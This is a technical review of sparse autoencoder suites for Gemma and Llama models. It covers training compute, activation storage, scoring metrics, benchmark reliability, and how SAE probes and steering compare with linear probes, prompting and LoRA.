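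Lieberum and colleagues report that one step for an SAE of this width took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, the run's about 1.95 million steps would take roughly 24 hours. With Qwen-Scope's 0.5 billion tokens, the run would take an hour and a half.

By the same formula, each of Gemma Scope's million-latent SAEs took about 256 times as much compute to train as one with 16,384 latents, because it had 64 times as many latents and was trained on four times as many tokens.

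Lieberum and colleagues report using over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for the whole project. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so at the same six operations per parameter per token, its training took $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A fifth of that is $6.3 \times 10^{22}$, enough for about 1,400 of the 24-hour runs.

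Summing the formula over the SAEs in Gemma Scope gives a similar total. One SAE for every combination of model, layer, site and width would take about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. With five sparsity settings for each, the estimate rises to $6 \times 10^{22}$, or 19% of GPT-3's compute. The sweep over sparsity therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the estimate. The million-latent SAEs account for almost 30% of it, although they cover only six combinations of model and layer. The estimate excludes transcoders, tuning runs and the compute needed to run Gemma itself.

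If Llama Scope used 3.2 billion tokens per SAE, training its 256 SAEs took about $3.3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, roughly a twentieth of Gemma Scope's total. Much of the difference arises because Llama Scope used a single sparsity setting.

Smaller projects can train SAEs with far fewer tokens and less compute. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes training 30 SAEs on Gemma 2 9B in about 60 hours using two Nvidia A800 GPUs. Each SAE was trained on about 0.5 billion tokens. Training 30 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B took 17 hours.

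### Storing activations or generating them again

SAEs are trained on activations, which come from running the language model. Running a model with 9 billion parameters takes about 18 billion operations per token, about three times as many as training the 131,072-latent SAE on that token. Rerunning the model for every SAE would therefore use more compute than training the SAEs themselves.

Google DeepMind saved the activations. Each activation from the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 four-byte numbers, so 8 billion activations take up about 100 tebibytes (TiB), where 1 TiB is about 1.1 trillion bytes. Storing activations from every layer and site of the 2B and 9B models took about 17 pebibytes (PiB), or 1,024 TiB each, and the whole project took about 20 PiB.

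Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them once more. They reused most sets many times, since they trained SAEs with at least two widths and several sparsity settings at every site in the 2B and 9B models. Storage also let them retrain an SAE whenever they wanted. The disks have to be fast as well as large, because training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed requires reading more than 1 GiB of data per second. Runs on the same site therefore shared the data they read.

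The Fudan group generated activations during training. At 3.2 billion tokens and two bytes per number, saving them for all 128 training positions would have taken about 3.4 petabytes. Storage would also have helped less because Llama Scope has only two SAEs per position. Lieberum and colleagues themselves say that generating activations as needed makes more sense when disk space is limited or the exact settings are known in advance. One pass through the model can also supply activations to several SAEs at once, which reduces the computation per SAE.

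For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as for the first release, and trained more than a trillion parameters. They did not publish the token count, but the storage figure allows a rough estimate. Saving the activations from every site of all five base models in 32-bit precision would take about 10 megabytes per token, so 110 petabytes would hold about 11 billion tokens. That is within the first suite's range of 8 to 16 billion, but the estimate would change if the team used another precision or if chat data took up much of the space.

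### Starting from finished SAEs

The networks in Gemma Scope 2 that span several layers take more compute to train. Their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, and without special code, so does their compute. McDougall and colleagues used sparse computation to make compute grow roughly linearly, and saved more time by building the networks from SAEs they had already trained.

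Joining SAEs from different layers produced many duplicate latents, so the team went through the layers in order, taking the first latents from each Matryoshka dictionary and skipping any that closely resembled one already chosen. The combined network began with a high L0, which training lowered to the target over 50,000 steps. Like Llama Scope's falling $K$, this gave the latents time to adapt. In one network the team tracked, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting points, so the single-layer SAEs had already learned much of the final dictionary.

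The team also gave a few finished SAEs a short second round of training that takes the language model's predictions into account. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}.$$

MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL measures how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The coefficient $\alpha$ puts the two terms on the same scale, so $\beta = 1$ weights them equally. The training code recalculates $\alpha$ during training but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The method targets errors that affect the model's predictions, but each step has to run the later layers forwards and backwards even if the activations are already stored, which is a good reason to keep this phase short.

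### Numerical precision

Gemma Scope used 32-bit numbers throughout training. Llama Scope used bfloat16, a 16-bit format that halves the memory for each number. It cites a Gemma Scope test to justify this choice, but that test covered only SAEs that had finished training. In that test, converting both the SAEs and the language model to bfloat16 had a negligible effect on delta loss at a given L0.

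Training needs more numerical precision because it adds up millions of tiny changes. For a weight near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so ordinary rounding discards any change smaller than about 0.00003. Gemma Scope's learning rate starts at 0.000007, so most updates to such a weight would be lost. Llama Scope's peak rate of 0.0008 is well above the limit, but updates could start to disappear as the rate falls at the end of training.

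Many training systems avoid this by calculating in 16 bits but keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. The settings file for the Llama Scope SAE lists bfloat16 as its data type, which doesn't show whether the group also kept a 32-bit copy. The released SAEs evidently learned to reconstruct activations, so bfloat16 training can work, but only matched runs in bfloat16 and 32-bit would show whether it reduces quality.

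## Reading the published quality scores

Each suite comes with published scores for how accurately its SAEs reconstruct activations and how easily a reader can explain their latents. These scores also depend on the scoring formulas, activation sites and test texts, which differ between suites. Both Gemma Scope reports warn that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

### Two scores for the same reconstruction

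Llama Scope calculates explained variance without subtracting the mean activation, whereas Gemma Scope subtracts it, and this can make a large difference to a score. Suppose that activations at some site have an average squared length of 100, that the mean activation accounts for 50 of this, leaving a variance of 50, and that an SAE has an average squared error of 20. Llama Scope's formula gives an explained variance of 1 − 20/100 = 0.80. Gemma Scope's definition gives a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 20/50 = 0.40, which corresponds to an explained variance of 0.60. An SAE that returned the mean activation for every token would have an explained variance of 0.50 by Llama Scope's formula and 0 by Gemma Scope's.

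If the mean accounts for a fraction $m$ of the average squared length, the conversion is

$$\text{EV}_{\text{centred}} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{EV}_{\text{raw}}}{1 - m}.$$

Llama Scope's residual-stream SAEs at layer 15 score about 0.7 by the paper's own formula. If $m = 0.3$, that would convert to 0.57. Llama Scope doesn't report $m$, so anyone who wants to convert its scores has to run Llama on some text and measure $m$.

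The order of averaging can also change the score. Llama Scope gives its formula for a single activation and doesn't specify how to combine tokens. Suppose one token has a squared length of 1 and an error of 0.5, and another has a squared length of 9 and an error of 0.9. Each token's score is 1 minus its error divided by its squared length, so the scores are 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.70. Using the total error and total squared length instead gives a score of 0.86, because the longer activation counts for more.

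### Why delta loss depends on the site

Delta loss values at different sites are hard to compare, even though the metric has no denominator that papers could define differently. Suppose the residual stream has an average squared length of 100 and one MLP's output has an average squared length of 1, both with means near zero. At an FVU of 0.2, an SAE leaves a squared error of 20 in the stream but only 0.2 in the MLP output. Both errors end up in the same stream, so the residual-stream SAE disturbs later layers much more. This probably explains the higher delta loss of Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues add that replacing the whole stream with its mean also does far more damage than doing the same to one sublayer's output.

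*SAEBench* uses a score called loss recovered, which takes the importance of the site into account:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the language model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. Suppose the normal loss is 2.5, zeroing the residual stream raises it to 12.5, and zeroing one MLP's output raises it to only 2.6. A residual-stream SAE with a delta loss of 0.16 then recovers 98.4% of the loss, while an MLP SAE with a delta loss of 0.02 recovers 80%. The MLP SAE scores lower even though it raises the model's loss less, because it preserves a smaller share of what its site contributes.

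An SAE can therefore score in the high nineties and still do real damage to the model's performance. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) cites OpenAI's finding that inserting a TopK SAE into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with only 10% as much compute.

Within a single site, reconstruction error is a better guide to delta loss. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the errors of Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of the 9B model into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. Each part raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size. This supports comparing SAEs at that site by FVU, which takes less compute to measure than delta loss.

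### What text the scores come from

Lieberum and colleagues measured fidelity on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, while He and colleagues used 50 million held-out tokens. Both used text from the same distribution as their training data. The SAEBench fidelity test uses sequences of only 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Short sequences make SAEs look better because reconstruction error is lowest at the start of a text. Lieberum and colleagues saw signs of a similar pattern in delta loss, but those measurements were noisy.

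An average over one distribution also hides differences between kinds of text. Gemma Scope did poorly on Europarl, so its headline scores may overstate its quality for anyone studying how Gemma handles languages other than English.

### Inserting several SAEs at once

Published delta losses are measured with one SAE inserted at a time, but a circuit can run through many layers. Chen and colleagues inserted several of Llama Scope's wide SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B at once. With three, at layers 10, 20 and 30, the model's loss was 3.55 nats (natural-log units). With five, it was almost 10, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency. With seven, it was 7.83, lower than with five, but the sets of layers were different.

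These increases are larger than the single-site scores suggest. In He and colleagues' plots for layers 7, 15 and 23, no SAE raises the loss by much more than half a nat. But when several SAEs are inserted together, each one after the first receives activations that already contain errors, although it was trained only on intact ones. If the experiment also replaced activations at beginning-of-sequence markers, which Llama Scope excluded from training, that could explain some of the increase.

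Researchers who trace circuits have often added each SAE's error back into the model, which preserves the model's behaviour but puts terms into the circuit that nobody can interpret. Chen and colleagues instead fine-tuned the language model around the frozen SAEs, using small added matrices. This reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven SAEs and from 3.55 to 2.45 with three. Circuits traced this way would describe the fine-tuned model, though, and the original may work differently.

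### How the suites scored interpretability

He et al. drew 128 latents from each of six SAEs, 768 in all. For each latent, GPT-4o read the 20 contexts that activated it most strongly, described what they had in common, and rated the pattern from 1 (none discernible) to 5 (clear, with no exceptions). They also reviewed some of the latents by hand and found about 10% uninterpretable, in line with GPT-4o's ratings, but did not try to distinguish between the higher scores.

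That 10% comes from only a small part of the suite. Half of the 768 latents came from ReLU SAEs that the group trained for comparison. The other half came from narrow residual-stream SAEs at three layers, so the test included no wide dictionaries, attention or MLP SAEs, or transcoders.

Scoring only the strongest activations also leaves out most of what a latent does. If a latent fires on 10,000 tokens in a sample, its top 20 contexts cover 0.2% of them. A latent could fire strongly on pandemics and weakly on a mixture of unrelated subjects, and still get a 5. He et al. acknowledge this limitation, noting that ratings of the strongest examples may not show the improvement TopK and JumpReLU make by removing weak activations. These ratings cannot reveal absorption either.

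For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used a classification test. A language model reads some sequences on which a latent fires and some on which it doesn't, and writes an explanation. The model then receives the explanation with a shuffled list of sequences and has to pick the ones on which the latent fires. This test is stricter because the explanation has to make correct predictions. Its difficulty depends on which sequences are used as examples where the latent doesn't fire, and McDougall and colleagues don't say how they chose them. If a latent fires on one character's name, the explanation "fantasy novels" would be enough to distinguish pages with that name from random web pages, but not from other pages of the same book.

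*SAEBench* has a similar test and describes it in more detail. For each latent, GPT-4o mini predicts whether the latent fires on each of 14 sequences. Two contain the latent's strongest activations, two come from a sample weighted towards stronger activations, and ten are random. If the latent doesn't fire on any of the random sequences, always answering "doesn't fire" would be right 71% of the time. A widely used 65K Gemma Scope SAE scores 0.84 on this test, which is more usefully compared with 0.71 than with zero.

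An SAE can score well even if its latents don't reflect anything the language model has learned. The SAEBench team trained SAEs on Pythia 1B and on a copy with random weights. The SAEs for the trained model had only slightly higher interpretability scores, although they were much better at detecting labelled concepts. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, so its SAEs can probably learn latents for particular words, which are easy to explain.

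### Where fidelity and usefulness part

Fidelity and sparsity together are not enough to identify a good SAE. With unlimited width, an SAE could have a separate latent for every activation it might encounter. It would reconstruct perfectly at an L0 of 1 and tell a researcher nothing. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues built *SAEBench* to test other properties as well. It has eight tests:

| Test | Procedure |
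|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Insert the reconstruction and compare the model's loss with its loss when zeros replace the activation |
| Automated interpretability | Check whether a written explanation predicts when a latent fires |
| Sparse probing | Train a simple classifier to detect a labelled concept from one to five latents |
| Absorption | Measure how much of a token's first-letter information comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter |
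| RAVEL | Swap latent values between two entities to change one fact but not others, such as the country Paris is in but not its language |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier on male professors and female nurses, remove latents related to gender, and check whether it now classifies by profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Remove the latents for one class and check that only the classifier for that class gets worse |
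| Unlearning | Suppress latents related to hazardous biology and check that unrelated knowledge survives |

SAEBench includes more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. Their widths range from 4K to 65K and their L0 from about 20 to 1,000. All the SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order, so differences in score should come mostly from the designs.

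On Gemma, at an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best fidelity, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing (a ReLU variant with a changing penalty) and plain ReLU. The order differed on other tests. At an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. P-annealing beat Gated on absorption but had worse fidelity. Plain ReLU SAEs ranked last in fidelity, but those with an L0 above 200 gave the best results when a classifier could use only one latent.

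Width also had mixed effects. Wider dictionaries scored better on loss recovered and automated interpretability, but most designs scored worse on absorption and SCR. Matryoshka SAEs were the main exception, as their absorption rose only slightly with width and their SCR scores generally improved. For most designs, the decline in SCR persisted when the team varied how many latents it removed. The number matters because a fixed number of latents is a smaller share of a wider dictionary, which could lower the score.

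Gemma Scope shows the same conflict. The team tested its SAEs at three layers of the 2B model and three of the 9B, with widths from 16K to 1M latents. Wider SAEs had better loss recovered and interpretability scores but did worse on absorption, SCR and TPP. A user who chose by delta loss alone would pick a 1M-latent SAE and could get the one that separates concepts least cleanly. Scores also depended on the layer. Sparse probing worked better at later layers, whereas unlearning scores were near zero at the last layer tested in each model, whatever the width.

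No single L0 was best for every test. The SAEBench team suggests 50 to 150 as a compromise, but scores on RAVEL and TPP were best at values above 400. On Pythia 160M, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on SCR. The team suspects that such a small model represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work.

McDougall and colleagues published no scores on tasks like these for Gemma Scope 2, although its SAEs use Matryoshka training, which the fidelity scores undervalue. Users can produce some of the missing scores themselves. The full set of tests takes just under two hours for a 16K SAE on a single Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, plus a one-time setup of about two and a half hours.

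### How much of a score is noise

A difference between two scores means little if repeating the test would change it. David Chanin, who also worked on *SAEBench*, examined six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. In one part of the study, he ran each test five times on the same 65K Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the test's random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about $3.93s$ for a reader to be 95% confident that the difference is real.

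| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent, original 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the last line, another SAE would need nearly double the score to count as better. The first line comes from a version of sparse probing that the SAEBench developers added after publication. This version uses many more datasets and sets the classifier's penalty strength by cross-validation. It was the most reliable test in the study.

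These figures exclude the variation from retraining an SAE, which matters when comparing two recipes. Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs with one to four nested levels, using three training seeds for each version. The versions differed reliably on only seven of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction. On several tests, including SCR with 10 latents removed, a different version scored best with each seed. The average correlation between rankings from different tests was 0.08 across these similar SAEs and 0.44 across four more varied ones. Task scores can therefore help choose between quite different designs, but a single run is weak evidence about a small change to a recipe.

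### Tests with known features

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check it against. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The features vary in frequency, many are correlated, and about two-thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can appear only with its general one. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

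Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, despite poor explained variance. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were nearly equal. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which repeatedly select the latent that best fits the remaining error, explained the most variance, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features by packing them into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well, because they were using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. This is direct evidence that an SAE can have a better fidelity score and a worse dictionary.

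The overall pattern did not change with the depth of the hierarchies in the artificial data. This is some evidence against the concern that the hierarchies favour Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed with such structure in mind. The larger uncertainty is whether real features are directions that combine as simply as those in the artificial data.

Chanin then used the artificial data to test the benchmark's scores on 35 SAEs of five designs. Sparse probing generally gave higher scores to SAEs whose directions were closer to the true features, but it stopped distinguishing between good ones. When the probes used 16 latents, nearly all the SAEs detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while the average cosine similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. With 10 latents removed, TPP scores barely correlated with this similarity, and SCR scored 11 of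 the trained SAEs higher than a perfect dictionary built from the true features.

SCR and TPP scores had also tended to fall as SAEs trained for longer, and Chanin recommends against using either metric. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five tests in the original benchmark, including these two. With SCR and TPP discounted, the evidence for Matryoshka training now comes from sparse probing, RAVEL, absorption and the artificial data. Chanin did not examine absorption, because it targets one specific defect.

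## Testing the released dictionaries against simpler methods

SAEBench and similar benchmarks mainly compare SAEs with one another. Users also need to know whether an SAE does a task better than a simpler method, such as a prompt or a linear probe. In the main tests of this, most of them on Gemma Scope, the simpler method usually did better when researchers had labelled examples of the concept they cared about. Fewer controlled tests cover cases where researchers don't know beforehand which concept to look for.

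### Classifiers built on latents

A linear probe classifies texts by a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and an SAE probe by a weighted sum of a few latents:

$$\text{linear probe: } w \cdot x + b, \qquad \text{SAE probe: } \sum_{i \in S} c_i f_i(x) + b.$$

Here $S$ is a small set of latents that separate the two classes well in the training data. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so it can make the information there easier to use but can't add any. For Gemma 2 9B, a linear probe has to learn 3,584 weights, while an SAE probe with 16 latents has to learn only 16 once the latents are chosen. If the latents match real concepts, the SAE probe should do better than the linear probe when there are few training examples or some labels are wrong.

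Kantamneni et al. (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea with Gemma Scope SAEs on 113 classification datasets. They made the task harder in four ways: fewer examples, rarer positive cases, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes won on some datasets. But according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, they did worse than logistic regression, the standard linear probe, when there were few examples, when labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data.

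A method that performs worse on average can still be useful if a user can tell when it will perform better. Kantamneni et al. therefore compared ensembles of baseline probes with ensembles that also included SAE probes. Adding the SAE probes gave no consistent improvement.

In the original title of their post on the team's project, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels said SAE probing was good for "absolutely something". They later changed the title and added a note that their results had become substantially more negative. Much of the change came from better baselines. SAE probes had seemed useful for finding spurious correlations and badly labelled datasets, but logistic regression worked as well on the same case studies. Pooling latents over all the tokens in a text also improved SAE probes, but most of their advantage disappeared when the team tried a logistic regression probe that learns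 which tokens to attend to.

In a post on detecting personal information for Rakuten, Goodfire objects that recent evaluations mostly used clean labels and test data similar to the training data. SAE probes might do better in messier conditions. The objection has some merit, because artificial label noise is tidier than the errors in a company's data. But Kantamneni et al. chose noisy labels and shifted data because they expected SAEs to help there.

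More training text probably wouldn't close the gap, since Ghosh and colleagues found that it barely affected single-latent probing. Reducing absorption could help, since an absorbed latent fails to activate on some cases that a classifier needs to detect. But a linear probe trained on enough good labels can still learn its own direction, whichever recipe was used to train the SAE. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes further work on more ambitious kinds of SAE as reasonable, but distinguishes this from believing that current SAEs are already great.

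### Detecting harmful requests

In the March 2025 update that introduced the frequency penalty, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested the company's own SAEs on a safety task. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in user prompts, then tested them on prompts from different sources.

An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE latent could not fit the training data, but about 20 together could. Those latents also worked on new prompts similar to the training data, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

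The team then trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions. It also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than the probe on the original activations, so part of the problem lay in what the SAE had discarded. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error, a probe's output splits into

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e.$$

A probe on an SAE's reconstruction can't use information that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If harmful intent accounts for 0.2% of the variance in the activations and the SAE leaves 20% unexplained, the SAE could lose the whole signal, and that loss would make up only 1% of its error.

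Training SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe, so that half came from the training recipe. This agrees with the finding that an SAE trained on chats represents refusal better than one trained on the Pile. The cause of the other half is harder to identify. A wider dictionary or a higher L0 would reduce the SAE's reconstruction error, but a probe on the original activation has none.

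After this result and parallel work elsewhere, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though it had found SAEs fairly helpful for spotting problems in datasets. It also kept building them. Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, who both worked on the update, were among those who released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later, with chat-trained SAEs, the kind the result had favoured.

### AxBench

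In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model to include the concept in its answers. They used Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs at two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For the 2B model, they had to use SAEs trained on the base version.

The benchmark takes 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia's descriptions of the SAE latents, so each concept has a latent that is supposed to represent it. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 texts that contain it, and another 72 texts without it served as negative examples. The supervised methods learned from these texts, while the basic SAE method used the latent with the matching description.

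The detection score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, each method had to answer ordinary instructions while working in the concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean

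$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}.$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the score 0. An average score of 0.165 could therefore mean that 11% of the answers scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Ask a model to judge the text, or tell it to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tune small added matrices for each concept | Not tested | 0.615 |
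| ReFT-r1 | Train one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | Use the latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen by examples | Use the latent that best separates the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Train a classifier on the activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
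| Bag of words | Train a classifier on word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |

The scores are averages over the four layers. In detection, choosing the latent with labelled examples instead of its description raised the SAE's score from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about 90% of the gap to the best method. So most of the failure came from poor descriptions, and the dictionaries usually contained a latent that detected the concept well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions tend to concern single tokens and miss more abstract patterns. But an SAE that needs labelled examples loses its main advantage over a linear probe, and a classifier that only counts words scored about as well.

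For steering, by contrast, choosing a latent by examples did not help. The linear probe detected concepts very well but steered worse than the SAEs. One reason is that the best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the direction that adds it. Suppose a concept adds a vector $a$ to the activation, and everything else in the activation varies with covariance $\Sigma$. The best linear detector points along $\Sigma^{-1}a$, which gives less weight to directions that vary a lot for other reasons, while steering requires $a$ itself. An SAE has separate encoder and decoder directions for detection and steering, but a latent that fires in the right places can still have a decoder direction with little effect on the answer.

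### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench used the wrong latents. They distinguish latents that mainly detect something in the input from latents that mainly push the model towards certain output words.

To find the second kind, they first project a latent's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary, which gives the 20 tokens that it most directly promotes. They then give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", strongly amplify the latent and look at the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens. If this token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of size $V$, they calculate

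$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p.$$

The output score is the rise in $P$ caused by the intervention. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the score almost equals the rise in probability for any token near the top of the ranking. The test requires one pass through the model and no labelled examples.

In Gemma Scope's 16K SAEs, latents in the first half of the model mostly detected inputs, while those with high output scores appeared in the last third. Few latents had both high input and high output scores. A layer 8 latent fired on the word "primary", but amplifying it only made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a layer 22 latent that promoted "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Even latents with high scores of both kinds could cause repetition, as when one for "contact" made the model write "lenses" over and over.

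Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with output scores above a threshold. They did not rerun the other methods, whose scores in this table come from AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
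| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but the filter explains only part of it. At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement came before any filtering, as the SAE score rose from 0.140 to 0.387. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge may have caused this rise. At layer 20, the filter accounts for about 70% of the gain.

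The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the averages for LoRA and ReFT-r1 cover all 500. In another of the team's experiments, a much looser threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. A user who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find that the filter has removed its latent.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, and looked for Gemma Scope latents that fired often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others. Their matching score penalises false alarms heavily:

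$$\frac{2\,\text{TPR}}{2\,\text{TPR} + 999\,\text{FPR} + \text{FNR}}.$$

TPR is the share of tagged posts in which the latent fires often enough to count as active, FNR is the share of tagged posts in which it doesn't, and FPR is the share of other posts in which it does. A latent that is active in 50% of baseball posts and 0.1% of other posts scores 0.40, while one that is active in 90% of baseball posts and 1% of other posts scores only 0.15.

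For each forum they kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag, after discarding rare tags and latents with very low output scores. They then steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32 by setting the chosen latent to a fixed value $\alpha$ and adding back the SAE's reconstruction error. This amounts to

$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\,d_i,$$

so the SAE's errors on everything else do no harm. With the latents from several forums, steering matched AxBench's LoRA score. Removing the output score from the selection made little difference, which suggests that accurate labels alone can find latents that steer well.

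Prompting still scored higher than the latents on the same concepts. The latents came close to prompting on the rating for the concept's presence, so most of their remaining disadvantage was in relevance and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a controlled form of damage to the model. Methods that don't use SAEs have this problem too, since Wu and colleagues found that every steering method made answers less relevant as they increased its strength.

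The result is also relevant to the dispute over L0. If a low L0 mixes parts of other features into decoder directions, the sparsest SAEs should steer badly. Jørgensen and Hansen used SAEs with an L0 of about 10 and found that steering changed little when they switched to denser ones. But they tested only the best-matching latents, which may be the least affected by this mixing. Their experiments suggest that better labels matter more for steering than a different L0.

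The LoRA score that these papers use as a target is low. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on AxBench's concepts with Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.64 in the original benchmark. The settings differ, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but an SAE that matches the original LoRA score may still score well below a carefully trained LoRA.

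A concept can also be spread across several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) shows, across several steering methods and tasks, that the latents with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour are not the best set for steering. Latents whose directions resemble a linear probe's tend to steer about equally well, and the paper suggests adding those that feature splitting has separated. Users would have fewer of these latents to find and add if the training recipe split concepts less.

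### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

The tests so far ask whether another method does a job better. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ask whether an SAE needs to learn its directions to get good scores. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted versions:

- In a frozen decoder SAE, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values. Training can change only when each latent fires.
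- In a soft-frozen decoder SAE, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In a frozen encoder SAE, the encoder directions stay random. Training can change the thresholds and what each latent writes.

They trained these networks themselves on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with 500 million tokens and an expansion factor of 32, so the test did not use the released suites. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. RAVEL is SAEBench's fact-swapping test.

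| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The gap in automated interpretability scores was similarly small. A language model's explanations predicted when latents fired, with 90% accuracy for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 70%.

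Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but that conclusion depends on picking the best baseline for each test. The frozen decoder came closest on probing and fell far behind on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three seeds, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equal.

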